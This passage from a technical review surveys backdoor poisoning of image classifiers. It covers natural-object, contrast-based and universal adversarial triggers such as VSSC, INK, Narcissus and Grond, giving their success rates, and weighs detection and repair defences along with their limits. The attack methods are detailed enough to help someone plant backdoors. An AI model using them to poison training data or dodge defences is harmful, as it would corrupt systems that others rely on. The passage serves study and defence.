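In a face-verification network with 1% poisoning, people wearing a real bandana passed as the target person in 91.64% of comparisons, and people wearing green glasses in 80.52%. These figures may overstate the attack's effect, because a trigger with little effect may score well above zero by this measure. Two of the faint triggers scored just under 50%, both before and after printing.

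### Can people tell?

Wang and colleagues also tested whether people notice the added object. They showed 40 participants ten pictures of dogs with a generated harness, mixed with ten genuine pictures of dogs in harnesses, and asked which were poisoned, collecting 800 answers. They collected another 800 for each of five earlier attacks, using ten triggered and ten clean pictures each time. These attacks included SIG, which adds faint stripes, and SSBA, which hides a different faint pattern in every image. Participants first learned how each attack worked.

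| Attack | Triggered images judged clean | Clean images judged triggered | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIG | 1.0% | 1.3% | 1.1% |
| Blend | 2.0% | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| BppAttack | 13.8% | 29.0% | 21.4% |
| SSBA | 33.75% | 34.75% | 34.3% |
| WaNet | 42.3% | 28.5% | 35.4% |
| VSSC, harness | 58.5% | 44.0% | 51.3% |

Participants flagged 41.5% of the generated harnesses and 44.0% of the real ones, so they could not tell the two apart. The faint triggers were all easier to spot, and people who knew what to look for almost never missed SIG or Blend.

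The comparison is uneven, however. Any visible trace of tampering revealed the faint triggers, but every picture in the VSSC test contained a harness, so knowing that the trigger was a harness did not help. The study shows that the generator draws convincing harnesses, but a curator who learned the trigger could still pull out every dog in a harness and check its label. VSSC gives its poisoned images false labels, so a dog of another breed would still be labelled "Maltese dog", however good the harness looked.

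The choice of object also favoured the attack. Dogs often wear harnesses, and the participants saw only ten generated examples. A red flower is more unusual on a dog and had the higher ASR, but participants were not asked about it.

### An ordinary photograph in the wrong place

A trigger can have natural content and still look out of place. Xu and colleagues shrank a photograph of a car to 8×8 pixels and pasted it onto 5% of the CIFAR-10 training images. A tiny car covering a sixteenth of a picture of a frog would look odd to most people, but the experiment is still useful because it tests whether natural content makes a backdoor harder to remove.

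The team installed the trigger with their own attack, Grond, in which the attacker controls training and repeatedly weakens the channels that seem to be involved in the backdoor. They then tried two repairs: CLP, which prunes suspicious channels, and FT-SAM, a form of fine-tuning.

| Labels of poisoned images | Target class | ASR, no defence | ASR after CLP | ASR after FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
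| Changed | Automobile | 100% | 100% | 12.17% |
| Changed | Airplane | 100% | 100% | 7.39% |
| Correct | Automobile | 74.64% | 70.66% | 9.38% |
| Correct | Airplane | 94.42% | 93.50% | 31.37% |

When the labels were changed, CLP did not weaken the backdoor, while FT-SAM removed it almost completely but lowered benign accuracy by two to three points. Little can be concluded about the photograph from the CLP result, because Grond chooses which channels to damp with the same measure that CLP uses to choose which ones to prune. The training procedure alone could explain why pruning failed.

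FT-SAM is the more informative test. When Xu and colleagues used optimised noise as the trigger in the same procedure, with correct labels, the ASR after FT-SAM was 80.07%. The photograph's ASR was far lower under the same conditions, so the weakness lay in the trigger. They attribute this to how poorly one shrunken picture represents the features of its class. They tried only one photograph on one dataset, and a better-chosen photograph might do better.

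In the rows with correct labels, the small picture of a car worked better as a trigger when the target class was "airplane" than when it was "automobile". A likely reason is that the poisoned images in the automobile case already showed full-sized cars, so the network could classify them without learning the small one.

### An attribute that images already have

An attacker can also leave the pixels alone. Liu, Yi and colleagues (2023), in *INK*, used an image's contrast as the trigger, measured by the variance of its grey levels:

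$$S(x)=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(g_i-m)^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of pixels, $g_i$ is the average of pixel $i$'s three colour values, and $m$ is the mean of all the $g_i$. The variance is high in a picture with deep shadows and bright highlights and low in a misty one.

In the version called INK-I, the attacker finds training images whose variance exceeds a threshold and changes their labels to the target class. The images are unchanged, so the L_p norm of the change is zero. By contrast, DFST, which also counts as a natural trigger, makes the largest L2 change in Tajalli and colleagues' CIFAR-10 measurements. To activate the backdoor later, the attacker can slightly raise an image's contrast or choose one whose contrast is already high enough. A second version, INK-L, keeps the labels correct but must alter the images.

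Contrast also survives many image treatments. Flipping a picture only rearranges its pixels, so the variance doesn't change. Rotating it may turn the corners black. If the blackened pixels make up a share $r$ of the picture and were typical of it, the variance is still at least $1-r$ times its original value.

Liu, Yi and colleagues designed INK-I to survive distillation. In distillation, the owner of a suspect network (the teacher) trains a second network (the student) to imitate it on a smaller set of trusted images. Most backdoors disappear because the trusted images contain no triggers, so the student has no triggered behaviour to copy. INK-I's trigger is high contrast, which some trusted images have naturally. The teacher assigns these images to the target class, and the student learns to do the same. After distillation, earlier attacks had an average ASR of 1.4%, while INK-I kept an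 ASR of more than 98%.

The backdoor thus survives only because ordinary images set it off. If the attacker relabels every training image above the threshold, the share of ordinary images that activate the backdoor should roughly match the poisoning rate. At a rate of 5%, the model would mislabel about one ordinary image in twenty.

### Common objects misfire and rare ones stand out

Any natural trigger can activate the backdoor by accident. If a share $q$ of ordinary images contains the trigger object and the attack success rate is $a$, the backdoor causes the model to misclassify about $qa$ of ordinary images. For example, if 2% of the dogs in front of a camera wear a harness and the attack success rate is 90%, the model mislabels 1.8% of the dogs, or 180 in 10,000. This would be hard to notice from average accuracy, but someone who looked through the mistakes might spot it, because all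 180 dogs would be wearing a harness and the model would have labeled them as the same breed.

A trigger object that is common in clean images also interferes with training the backdoor. Suppose an attacker poisons 5% of 20,000 images, or 1,000. If the object appears in 2% of the other 19,000, the network sees 380 more images that contain it, nearly all with labels other than the target class. About 72% of the images with the object are then labelled as the target class. At a poisoning rate of 0.3%, the object appears in 60 poisoned images and about 400 clean ones, and the share drops to 13%. The harness's lower ASR in Wang and colleagues' tests fits this pattern, since the dog photographs already included some real harnesses, but the generator may also have drawn flowers more clearly.

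If real objects activate the backdoor less often than generated ones, as the flower experiment suggests, accidental activations will be rarer than calculated. This helps the attacker little, because real objects placed on purpose will also fail to activate it more often.

Rare objects avoid these accidents but are harder to place convincingly. Wang and colleagues built a dataset that mixed animals with vehicles and found no object that suited both. A red flower had a high attack success rate in every class but looked unrealistic on some of the vehicles. A collar suited the animals, but using it meant leaving the vehicles out of the attack. Many objects don't work even in a uniform dataset. When the team tried to poison 10% of the dog photographs with a food bag, they reached only 0.91% because few of the generated pictures passed the quality check.

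Attackers can instead choose a trigger from the objects already in the dataset, such as the tennis balls in ImageNet's photographs. They then have no edits to hide, but they are limited to the number and variety of images of that object in the dataset.

An unusual version of a common object is a possible compromise. Wang and colleagues' face-verification trigger is a pair of green glasses, which few people wear, so it would seldom appear by chance but would still look natural. However, the attacker cannot keep such a trigger private, because any stranger wearing green glasses could pass as the target person.

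## Triggers made from the features of the target class

Attackers can also build a trigger from image features that people do not notice. A network trained to recognise birds learns the shapes of beaks and wings, but also faint pixel patterns that are more common in photographs of birds. An attacker can find such a pattern and add it to a picture of a lorry. A person sees slight noise at most, but the pattern makes the network more likely to classify the picture as a bird. This is a second sense of "benign feature", in which the trigger uses something that a clean model already relies on to classify images.

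### Features that only the network uses

Researchers distinguish robust features from non-robust ones. Take a task with two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, and let a feature be any number $f(x)$ calculated from the image, shifted so that it averages zero. The feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label, and robust if that remains true after the worst small change $\delta$ that someone could make to the image:

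$$\text{useful: }\;\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]>0\qquad\qquad \text{robust: }\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]>0$$

A useful feature is non-robust if a small change to the image can make it misleading. Changing each pixel by a few brightness steps leaves the outline of a wing intact, but it may erase a faint texture, and it can also create that texture in a picture of something else. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not favor the outline over the texture.

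An adversarial example usually contains a perturbation calculated for that one image. In 2017, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues described universal adversarial perturbations, which are single patterns that fool a network on most images. A universal pattern that pushes images towards one chosen class is an obvious candidate for a trigger, because the attacker can calculate it once and add it to any image.

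The linear model used earlier for faint triggers also illustrates how much stronger such a pattern is than random noise. Suppose the weighted sum $w\cdot x$, with $w$ again of length 1, measures the evidence for "bird", and the weights on all $n=3{,}072$ values of a CIFAR-10 image are equal in size but can be positive or negative. Changing every value by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign raises the sum by $\epsilon\sqrt{n}$. Random noise drawn evenly between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$ raises some terms and lowers others, so its effect has an average of zero and a standard deviation of $\epsilon/\sqrt{3}$. In this illustration, the aligned pattern is therefore $\sqrt{3n}=96$ times as strong as typical noise, although neither changes any value by more than $\epsilon$.

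### How the attacker finds the pattern

Three attacks rest on this principle: AdvDoor, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2021, the attack that Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) presented in *Narcissus*, and Grond, whose trigger Xu and colleagues call UPGD, for universal projected gradient descent. The attacker trains a separate network, the surrogate, and looks for one small perturbation that moves its predictions towards the target class:

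$$\delta^*=\arg\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\sum_{x\in D}\ell\big(f_s(x+\delta),\,t\big)$$

Here $f_s$ is the surrogate, $t$ is the target class, $\ell$ is the loss, $D$ is the set of images used in the search, and $\epsilon$ is the largest change allowed to any value. The surrogate's weights stay fixed, and only $\delta$ changes. The search repeatedly adjusts $\delta$ to reduce the loss and cuts any change larger than $\epsilon$ back to the limit. The final trigger uses nearly all of the allowed change. The Narcissus trigger for CIFAR-10 has a limit of 16/255, or 0.0627, and the L1 norm that Tajalli and colleagues measured corresponds to an average change of 0.061 per value.

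The attacks differ in their choice of $D$. UPGD uses images of every class, so it searches for a pattern that gets lorries and frogs classified as birds. Zeng and colleagues use only images from the target class, so they search for a pattern that makes the surrogate more confident that images of birds show birds. They argue that such a pattern points towards the inside of the class and depends less on a particular network's decision boundaries.

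This choice also means that the attacker needs to know less. For example, someone who contributes photographs of their own face to a dataset does not have everyone else's. In place of the other training images, Zeng and colleagues used public images of a similar kind. For the CIFAR-10 attack, they trained their surrogate model first on Tiny-ImageNet images, which shared no classes with the victim's data, and then on examples of the target class.

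The patterns work on networks other than the surrogate. Zeng and colleagues tried nine pairings of three network designs, and the ASR ranged from 82.05% to 100%. Xu and colleagues found that a UPGD pattern calculated on ResNet18 had an ASR of at least 91.83% on each of four other designs. On three of the four, it did better than a pattern calculated on the victim's own design. This suggests that different networks learn many of the same faint features from the data, and that the pattern doesn't depend on quirks of a single network.

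### Why the labels can stay correct

In a clean-label attack that targets the bird class, the poisoned pictures do show birds. The network can fit their labels by learning what birds look like, so training does little to make it learn the trigger. Zeng and colleagues found that clean-label versions of BadNets and Blend had to poison about 70% of the target class to exceed an ASR of 90% on CIFAR-10. At that rate, accuracy on clean pictures of birds fell from 94% to about 85%, while accuracy on every other class stayed above 89%. This gap could expose the attack.

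Turner and colleagues dealt with this problem by distorting the bird so that it became harder to learn from. Building the trigger from target-class features instead makes the trigger easier to learn. The network already tends to treat the pattern as evidence for "bird", so training only has to strengthen that connection rather than create one, as it must for an arbitrary patch.

The advantage is clearest when the attacker can poison very few images. Zeng and colleagues compared attacks on CIFAR-10, on PubFig (photographs of 83 public figures) and on Tiny-ImageNet. The table gives the ASR, with the number of poisoned images in the column headings.

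| Attack | Labels | CIFAR-10, 25 images | PubFig, 3 images | Tiny-ImageNet, 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Changed | 88.12% | 0.00% | 0.39% |
| Blend | Changed | 77.99% | 30.17% | 0.47% |
| BadNets | Correct | 2.60% | 0.00% | 0.23% |
| Blend | Correct | 1.40% | 1.55% | 0.52% |
| Turner and colleagues | Correct | 3.21% | 0.15% | 1.72% |
| Narcissus | Correct | 97.36% | 99.89% | 85.81% |

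On CIFAR-10, Narcissus lowered overall accuracy only from 95.59% to 95.20%, and accuracy on clean birds did not fall. Zeng and colleagues suggest that faces were the easiest case because they vary less than general photographs and because larger images leave more room for a pattern.

However, a trigger made from target-class features does not guarantee a successful attack when the poisoned images keep their correct labels. *Silent Killer* (2023) tested AdvDoor's kind of trigger, which works well with changed labels, in a clean-label attack on handwritten digits. The ASR was 78.72%. It rose to 97.03% with gradient alignment, which adjusts the poisoned images so that training on them pushes the weights in a direction that favours the backdoor. *Silent Killer* attributes the lower rate to competition between the trigger and the image's own features. If those features are easy to learn, as they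 probably are for digits, the network gains little from learning the trigger.

#### How much the victim has to change

Tajalli and colleagues computed a score that approximates how much a backdoor must change the network. For each channel in the last convolutional layer, they divided the backdoored network's response to the trigger by a clean network's response. They multiplied this ratio by an estimate of the channel's influence on later layers, then averaged over the channels. On CIFAR-10, with 5% of the training set poisoned, the score was 16.2 for BadNets and 2.15 for Narcissus.

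Trigger size explains some of that gap, because a clean network already responds strongly to a large trigger, which lowers the ratio. DFST, the restyling attack, is a fairer comparison with Narcissus because its L2 norm is similar (10.8 against 9.98). DFST scored 3.70, so Narcissus still seems to need less change, but the advantage is much smaller than the comparison with BadNets suggests. Grond scored lowest, at 1.87, but its attacker also controls training and damps the channels involved.

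Zeng and colleagues argue that any attempt to remove the trigger must damage the model's accuracy, since the trigger is as persistent as the class's own features. Trigger inversion and fine-pruning both failed against it in their tests. An experiment by Xu and colleagues is evidence against this as a general rule. They poisoned the target class with the UPGD trigger but also added the trigger to images of other classes, with correct labels. When they added it to the other classes at half the rate used in the target class, the attack success rate (ASR) was 1.43%, and benign accuracy was still 94.09%. Even at a hundredth of the target-class rate, the ASR was only 26.83%. A network can therefore ignore the trigger and still recognise the target class about as well. But the training data has to contain these counterexamples, and a defender who doesn't know the trigger cannot supply them.

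### Three kinds of noise with the same limit

Xu and colleagues tested how much the content of a faint trigger matters by comparing three triggers with the same L-infinity limit of 8/255. They poisoned half of the bird images, or 5% of the CIFAR-10 training set, and kept the labels correct. The triggers were random noise, a perturbation calculated separately for each image, and the universal UPGD pattern.

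| Trigger | Benign accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 94.24% | 1.28% |
| Per-image perturbation | 94.77% | 69.33% |
| Universal perturbation | 93.43% | 98.04% |

All three triggers had the same size limit, but one failed and another almost always worked. So at this size, whether a trigger works depends on what it contains.

Grond's trigger had a larger L2 norm than the noise, even though both stayed within 8/255, because the search pushes most values close to that limit. Tajalli and colleagues measured 1.62 for Grond's trigger, while noise spread evenly between −8/255 and 8/255 has a norm of about 1.0 on a CIFAR-10 image. But a factor of 1.6 in size is a weak explanation for why the noise failed almost completely when Grond's trigger almost always worked.

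The universal pattern also beat the per-image perturbations, even though they could adapt to each picture. *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack* (2024) offers a likely reason: adversarial perturbations alone do not form a shortcut, a simple regularity that predicts the label. If every poisoned bird carries different noise, the network has no single pattern to learn. The universal trigger is both constant and already associated with the class. Because it is constant, however, a filter can look for the same pattern in many images.

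All three tests used Grond's modified training, which an attacker who only contributes images cannot use. Two other results suggest that the modification was not the reason for the universal trigger's success. On InceptionNeXt, a newer network design, the UPGD trigger had an ASR of 96.81% with ordinary training and 96.86% with modified training. Xu and colleagues also ran AdvDoor with the same pattern on ResNet18 and got an ASR of 100%. Neither result shows how well random noise would work as a trigger under ordinary training.

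*Narcissus* contains a similar comparison for smooth triggers. The original Narcissus pattern is full of fine detail, and a filter for unusual high frequencies flagged every triggered image. Zeng and colleagues then restricted the search to low frequencies, which cut the detection rate to 58.96%. They compared the result with an earlier smooth trigger that had passed through the same frequency filter but was not aligned with the target class. With correct labels and 0.8% of the training set poisoned, the earlier trigger had an ASR of 12.71% and the smoothed Narcissus trigger had an ASR of 90.30%. The smoothing reduced benign accuracy to 93.16%.

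### Stronger in use than in training

Zeng and colleagues limited the Narcissus trigger to 16/255 in the poisoned training images, then multiplied it by three before adding it to the image meant to activate the backdoor. They justify the stronger trigger by arguing that new inputs get less scrutiny than training data, since they often arrive online and need an answer in real time.

Tajalli and colleagues measured both versions on CIFAR-10. The table adds two earlier attacks for comparison.

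| Trigger | L2 | L-infinity | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grond | 1.62 | 0.0348 | 0.934 |
| Narcissus, in training | 3.43 | 0.0627 | 0.818 |
| Narcissus, in use | 9.98 | 0.188 | 0.532 |
| Blend | 4.92 | 0.191 | 0.784 |
| DFST | 10.8 | 0.489 | 0.719 |

As with Adap-Blend, the Narcissus trigger changes images more at test time than in the poisoned training data, so measurements of the poisoned data are a poor guide to the triggered inputs. It changes the training images less than Blend does, but at test time it has the lowest SSIM of the ten attacks that Tajalli and colleagues measured. On Imagenette, too, its SSIM falls from 0.861 in the poisoned data to 0.615 in the triggered inputs, and its L2 norm rises from 8.55 to 24.6.

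Zeng and colleagues point out that the magnified Narcissus trigger is still smaller than those of the attacks they compare it with, which is true in the L-infinity norm but not in the L2 norm. Its L-infinity limit is 48/255, against 51/255 for Blend and 255/255 for a BadNets patch. Its L2 norm is twice that of Blend and three and a half times that of BadNets.

A careful curator may still notice even the fainter version used in training. Its SSIM is only a little higher than Blend's, and in the viewing tests described earlier, people who knew what to look for nearly always spotted Blend. The small number of poisoned images probably protects the attacker better. A curator who checks a random 1% of CIFAR-10's training set has about a 22% chance of seeing at least one of the 25 poisoned images.

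Narcissus does not need magnification if the attacker can poison more images. Xu and colleagues ran it at 16/255 in both stages with 5% of the training set poisoned (2,500 images instead of 25), and its ASR was 99.64%. Tajalli and colleagues tested the magnified version, so anyone comparing Narcissus results across papers has to check which strength each paper used.

### Backdoor or ordinary adversarial example?

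A trigger made from features of the target class may fool a clean network to some extent, even without poisoning. The attack success rate (ASR) counts every triggered image classified as the target class, so it can include errors that poisoning didn't cause. A yellow square, by contrast, doesn't make a clean road-sign network predict a speed limit, so an attacker who succeeds with it must have installed a backdoor.

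The obvious remedy is to try the same trigger on a clean network of the same design. Let $a_c$ be the success rate there and $a_p$ the rate on the poisoned network. If every image that fools the clean network also fools the poisoned one, the share of previously resistant images that poisoning won over is

$$\frac{a_p-a_c}{1-a_c}$$

*Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers* (2024) reports a test of targeted adversarial perturbations with an L-infinity limit of 8/255. The victim was a PreResNet18 network, trained either on clean data or on data with 1% of the images poisoned. The attackers calculated the perturbations on four surrogate models.

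| Surrogate | ASR, clean network | ASR, poisoned network | Resistant images won over |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 40.89% | 81.57% | 69% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 43.80% | 84.06% | 72% |
| ResNet18 | 61.36% | 96.82% | 92% |
| PreResNet18 | 75.52% | 96.52% | 86% |

The last column applies the formula above. Poisoning clearly raised the success rate in every row, but ordinary adversarial perturbations could achieve between half and just over three quarters of the reported success without it. Much of the 96.52% in the bottom row therefore can't be credited to the backdoor.

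*Enhancing Clean Label Backdoor Attack with Two-phase Specific Triggers* (2022) found a wider gap between clean and backdoored networks. Across limits from 10/255 to 30/255, the highest ASR was 45.65% on a clean network and 98.98% on a backdoored one.

Poisoning may have contributed little to the 69.33% that Xu and colleagues measured for per-image perturbations in the equal-limit comparison. That figure lies within the range that similar perturbations reached on a clean PreResNet18. The set-ups differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable.

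For universal patterns, the evidence that poisoning matters is stronger, though less direct. Zeng and colleagues list an ASR of 0.44% for a clean CIFAR-10 network, but they compare attacks with different triggers and do not say which trigger this figure is for. Tajalli and colleagues' results on Imagenette are more useful. Narcissus had an ASR of 13.6% with 0.3% of the training set poisoned, and 86.1% with 5% poisoned. A clean network would presumably have an ASR no higher than 13.6%, so most of the 86.1% came from poisoning. The effect of poisoning can't be estimated this way on CIFAR-10, because the ASR was already 98.9% at the lower rate.

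Adversarial training uses deliberately perturbed images with their correct labels to make a network rely less on non-robust features. Xu and colleagues applied it to a ResNet18 network with a Grond backdoor. Accuracy on images carrying tailored adversarial perturbations rose from 3.82% to 62.24%, so the network had lost most of its ordinary weakness to such perturbations, but the ASR fell only from 98.04% to 89.69%.

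The trigger made the adversarially trained network misclassify about four fifths of all test images. With perturbations calculated for each image, the network misclassified only 38%, including its ordinary mistakes. If those perturbations had the usual limit of 8/255, the trigger was within the range being searched, but the search failed to find it. That failure is hard to explain unless poisoning had taught the network to respond to this particular pattern.

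## Whether a trigger made of natural features can be detected in principle

An attacker who uses a hat or a harness as a trigger hopes that people will find nothing odd in the picture. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that no method at all can tell such a trigger from a feature that was already in the data, unless the defender assumes something about the data or the attack.

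### The argument

The argument has three premises:

1. A trigger is a feature that predicts a label. Khaddaj and colleagues define a feature as any yes-or-no property of an image, so "contains a yellow square" is a feature in the same sense as "contains cat ears".
2. Clean data already contains rare features that predict a label.
3. An attacker can choose a trigger that looks like one of these features.

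If all three are true, a defender who knows nothing about the data has no basis for calling one feature a backdoor and another natural.

The tennis ball is their main example of a natural trigger. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, has a "tennis ball" class, and adding a small ball to a picture of something else can make a network classify it as "tennis ball" even if nobody has poisoned the training data. Similarly, adding antlers to other CIFAR-10 images makes networks more likely to classify them as "deer".

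To show that an attacker can imitate such features, Khaddaj and colleagues pasted computer-generated hats onto some of ImageNet's cat pictures without changing the labels. Adding a hat to a picture from another class then made the trained network more likely to predict "cat".

These examples are not a formal proof, but the reasoning is easy to make exact. Suppose two training sets are identical and include many cats in hats, in one case because the photographers happened to meet them and in the other because an attacker arranged it. A detector that sees only the training set gets the same input either way, so however much computing power it has, it is as likely to raise a false alarm about the innocent set as to catch the attack.

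This strict version applies only if the poisoned training set could have arisen naturally, and many attacks with natural-looking triggers don't meet that condition. VSSC, for example, labels dogs of many breeds "Maltese dog", a mistake honest annotators would be very unlikely to make hundreds of times. A defender who looks for such errors makes only a modest assumption about the data, that most labels are correct.

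Khaddaj and colleagues sort existing defences by what they assume, and each assumption gives an attacker something to violate:

| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean images form separate groups in the network's activations | An attacker who knows the defence can design the attack to avoid this |
| The trigger has a certain form, such as a small size | A hat is large but still inconspicuous |
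| Poisoned images do not help the network classify clean ones | Some clean-label attacks use poisoned images that do help |
| The features needed for good accuracy each appear in many clean images | Many important features appear in only a few |

### Triggers that nobody planted

The tennis ball is a weak example of a backdoor. A picture of a dog with a tennis ball added does contain a tennis ball, and ImageNet allows only one label per picture, so the label "tennis ball" isn't clearly wrong.

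Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) provide better evidence in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, because they count a trigger only if people would still assign the picture to its original class. They searched 56 normally trained models for triggers of the forms used in 20 known types of backdoor attack, and found 315, with at least one in every model. A patch of about 22×22 pixels made one ImageNet network assign 93.82% of the 50,000 validation images to a single class. In a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, adding the word "tomatoes" could reverse the classification of 90% of the test reviews.

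These triggers arise naturally, but they don't have to look natural. Tao and colleagues attribute them mainly to the composition of the training data, and to a lesser extent to the network's design and training procedure. *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022) covers triggers that are natural in both origin and appearance. It uses objects already present in Open Images, another large photograph collection, and reports that networks learn them as triggers with only a small loss of accuracy on clean images.

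### Natural or merely dangerous?

The second premise is therefore well supported, but its importance depends on the defender's goal. A defender has to separate planted triggers from natural ones to investigate whether a supplier tampered with a model, but not to decide whether the model is safe to use, because an attacker can exploit the 22×22 patch whether or not someone planted it. Tao and colleagues retrained models to resist the triggers they had found, without needing to work out which ones an attacker might have planted. This removed the vulnerabilities and reduced accuracy by less than two percentage points.

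The defender still needs some way to decide which features are dangerous, because a network has to rely on some features to classify anything. Antlers, for example, are good evidence that an animal is a deer. A person can often judge a feature once they have seen it, and can tell without statistics that adding a hat to a picture of a horse shouldn't make the network label it a cat. Finding the hat among all the features that the network uses is harder.

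*EX-RAY* (Liu, 2021) proposes a test for whether a trigger was planted or occurs naturally. It finds the smallest set of features that separates the victim class from the target class, and treats a trigger as planted if it consists of different features. On thousands of models, the test removed 78% to 100% of the false alarms raised by an existing scanner, but increased the number of missed backdoors by up to 30%. The test assumes that planted triggers don't use the features that naturally separate the two classes. An attacker could try to violate that assumption with a trigger built from features of the target class, as in Narcissus.

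### What trusted images add

Suppose the defender also has clean photographs from the same source as the suspect ones, and that 1% of the clean cats wear hats but 10% of the suspect cats do. If the suspect photographs were innocent, hats would be equally common in both sets. The argument therefore fails for this trigger if the defender has clean data and thinks to count hats.

Detection is much harder when the defender has to consider every possible feature. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) studies a detector that is given the exact distribution of clean data, which is more information than any number of trusted samples would provide. The detector examines $N$ training samples and must decide whether an attacker has replaced some of them. If samples can take infinitely many values, then for every such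 detector there is some combination of clean data and attack against which it does no better than random guessing.

Real images can take a finite but enormous number of values. To keep its error rate at 10% against every combination in the theorem, a detector would need a training set of at least $10^{3697}$ samples for images the size of those in CIFAR-10. For Iris, a small table of flower measurements, the lower bound is only about ten samples.

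If clean data is spread evenly over a vast set of possible images, and the attacker draws only from a secret thousandth of them, every poisoned image is an ordinary image. A detector can then detect the poisoning only if the same image appears twice, and repeats become likely only when the number of draws approaches the square root of the size of the secret set.

Real photographs of hats resemble one another, so a detector that has seen some can recognise others without an exact repeat. The theorem covers every conceivable distribution, including ones with no such resemblance, and Pichler and colleagues say that detection can work in specific scenarios. They also prove that if the possible distributions are limited enough for a detector to learn from clean samples what counts as abnormal, enough trusted data brings its performance arbitrarily close to that of a detector that also knows the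 attack's distribution. Trusted data is therefore most useful to a defender who can rule out most distributions in advance.

### Repair without detection

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how a defender might remove a backdoor without finding it, comparing this to washing hands without first checking for germs.

Their simplest example is a program that adds numbers modulo $n$ (the result wraps round to zero at $n$) but gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To compute $x+y$, the user picks a random number $u$, uses the program to compute $x+u$ and $y-u$, and then uses it again to add the two results, so that $u$ cancels out. Each attempt takes three calls, so even if their error rates add up to 45%, more than half of the attempts should succeed. Repeating the process with new values of $u$ and taking the most common answer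 makes an error very unlikely, even though the user never learns which inputs were corrupted.

Goldwasser and colleagues extend the idea to machine-learning models whose correct labels nearly follow a mathematical rule, such as a linear or polynomial function. Their method requires no assumptions about the suspect model and no access to its weights. But no such rule is known for photographs. Nobody can work out whether a picture shows a cat by combining the labels of other, randomly chosen pictures.

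The claim that triggers and natural features are indistinguishable therefore doesn't rule out repair. However, this defence assumes that the correct labels follow a suitable rule, and Goldwasser and colleagues show that no method can meet their standard of secure repair for every distribution of data. Pruning and fine-tuning also don't require identifying the trigger, and they can be used on image classifiers, but they offer no comparable guarantee.

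### A detector that looks for the strongest feature

Since every defence needs an assumption, Khaddaj and colleagues choose one tied to the attack's success: that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. They measure strength by how much one more training image with the feature helps the network on other images that have it. Let $g(k)$ be the network's average margin on images with the feature when the training set contains $k$ such images. The margin is the network's score for the image's given label minus its highest score for any other label. The strength is then

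$$s(k)=g(k+1)-g(k)$$

A rare dog breed is a strong feature because one more training picture of it helps the model a lot with that breed, whereas one more picture with some sky in it changes little. Khaddaj and colleagues reason that a trigger has little effect on the model before poisoning and a large effect afterwards, so its margin must rise steeply at some point as poisoned images are added. They assume that it rises faster than the margin of any other feature found in the same number of images.

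The detector doesn't know what the trigger is, so it looks for a group of training images that help one another unusually strongly:

1. Train 100,000 networks, each on a random half of the training set, and record the margin on every image.
2. For each image $i$, fit a linear formula that predicts its margin from which images were in the training half. The weight $w_{ij}$ estimates how much training on image $j$ helps with image $i$.
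3. Search for the group $G$ of $p$ images, out of $n$, that maximises

$$\sum_{i\in G}\Big(\frac{1}{p}\sum_{j\in G}w_{ij}-\frac{1}{n-p}\sum_{j\notin G}w_{ij}\Big)$$

4. Score each image by how often it appears in the groups found, giving more weight to small groups. Remove the highest-scoring 10% of images and train a new network on the rest.

The expression in step 3 compares the help that the group's members get from one another with the help they get from everyone else. Khaddaj and colleagues prove that the poisoned images maximise it if the trigger is strong enough and the linear formulas are accurate enough. An exact search would take too long, and the number of poisoned images is unknown, so they use an approximate search that isn't guaranteed to find the poisoned images. They try ten group sizes from 10 to 5,120, start from 1,000 random groups of each size, and swap images in and out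 as long as the expression's value increases.

They tested the detector on CIFAR-10 against eight attacks. "Distorted" means the attacker first made the poisoned images harder to classify, as Turner and colleagues did.

| Attack | Poisoning rate | ASR, no defence | ASR after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty-label | 1.5% | 87.94% | 0.81% |
| Dirty-label | 5% | 96.38% | 1.44% |
| Dirty-label | 1.5% | 50.49% | 1.18% |
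| Dirty-label | 5% | 99.21% | 2.30% |
| Clean-label, distorted | 1.5% | 15.66% | 0.92% |
| Clean-label, distorted | 5% | 58.57% | 0.77% |
| Clean-label, undistorted | 5% | 26.09% | 3.56% |
| Clean-label, undistorted | 10% | 50.62% | 3.42% |

Every attack's success rate fell below 4%, although some attacks were already weak. Accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. Each experiment took about a day on 16 graphics processors, even with small images and a small network.

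The triggers in these tests were a single black pixel, a 3×3 black square and a three-part pattern. Khaddaj and colleagues did not test the detector on hats or tennis balls, the triggers that motivated the argument, so its performance on them is unknown.

#### When the trigger is not the strongest feature

One of the eight attacks violated the assumption by poisoning too many images. At a poisoning rate of 5%, a random half of the training set contained about 1,250 poisoned images, so one more made no difference to the network and the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. When Khaddaj and colleagues ranked the training images by estimated trigger strength, a poisoned image outranked a clean one only 60.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Training on random 30% subsets raised this to 99.34%. They used those subsets and removed 20% of the images to get the result in the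 second row of the table. They could see that the first attempt had failed because they knew which images were poisoned. A real defender would have to try several subset sizes without that knowledge.

An attacker could also use a trigger that is weaker than some natural feature found in the same number of images. Khaddaj and colleagues reply that the natural feature would then make a better trigger, so a defence would have no reason to single out the attacker's. This does little to help the defender, because the attacker knows that hats are the trigger and may be satisfied with a 60% success rate, while the detector might delete pictures of a rare dog breed and leave the hats in place.

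The detector also removes a fixed share of any training set, even a clean one, so its removals don't show whether anyone tampered with the set. It can still make a suspect set safer to use.

### Backdoors hidden by cryptography

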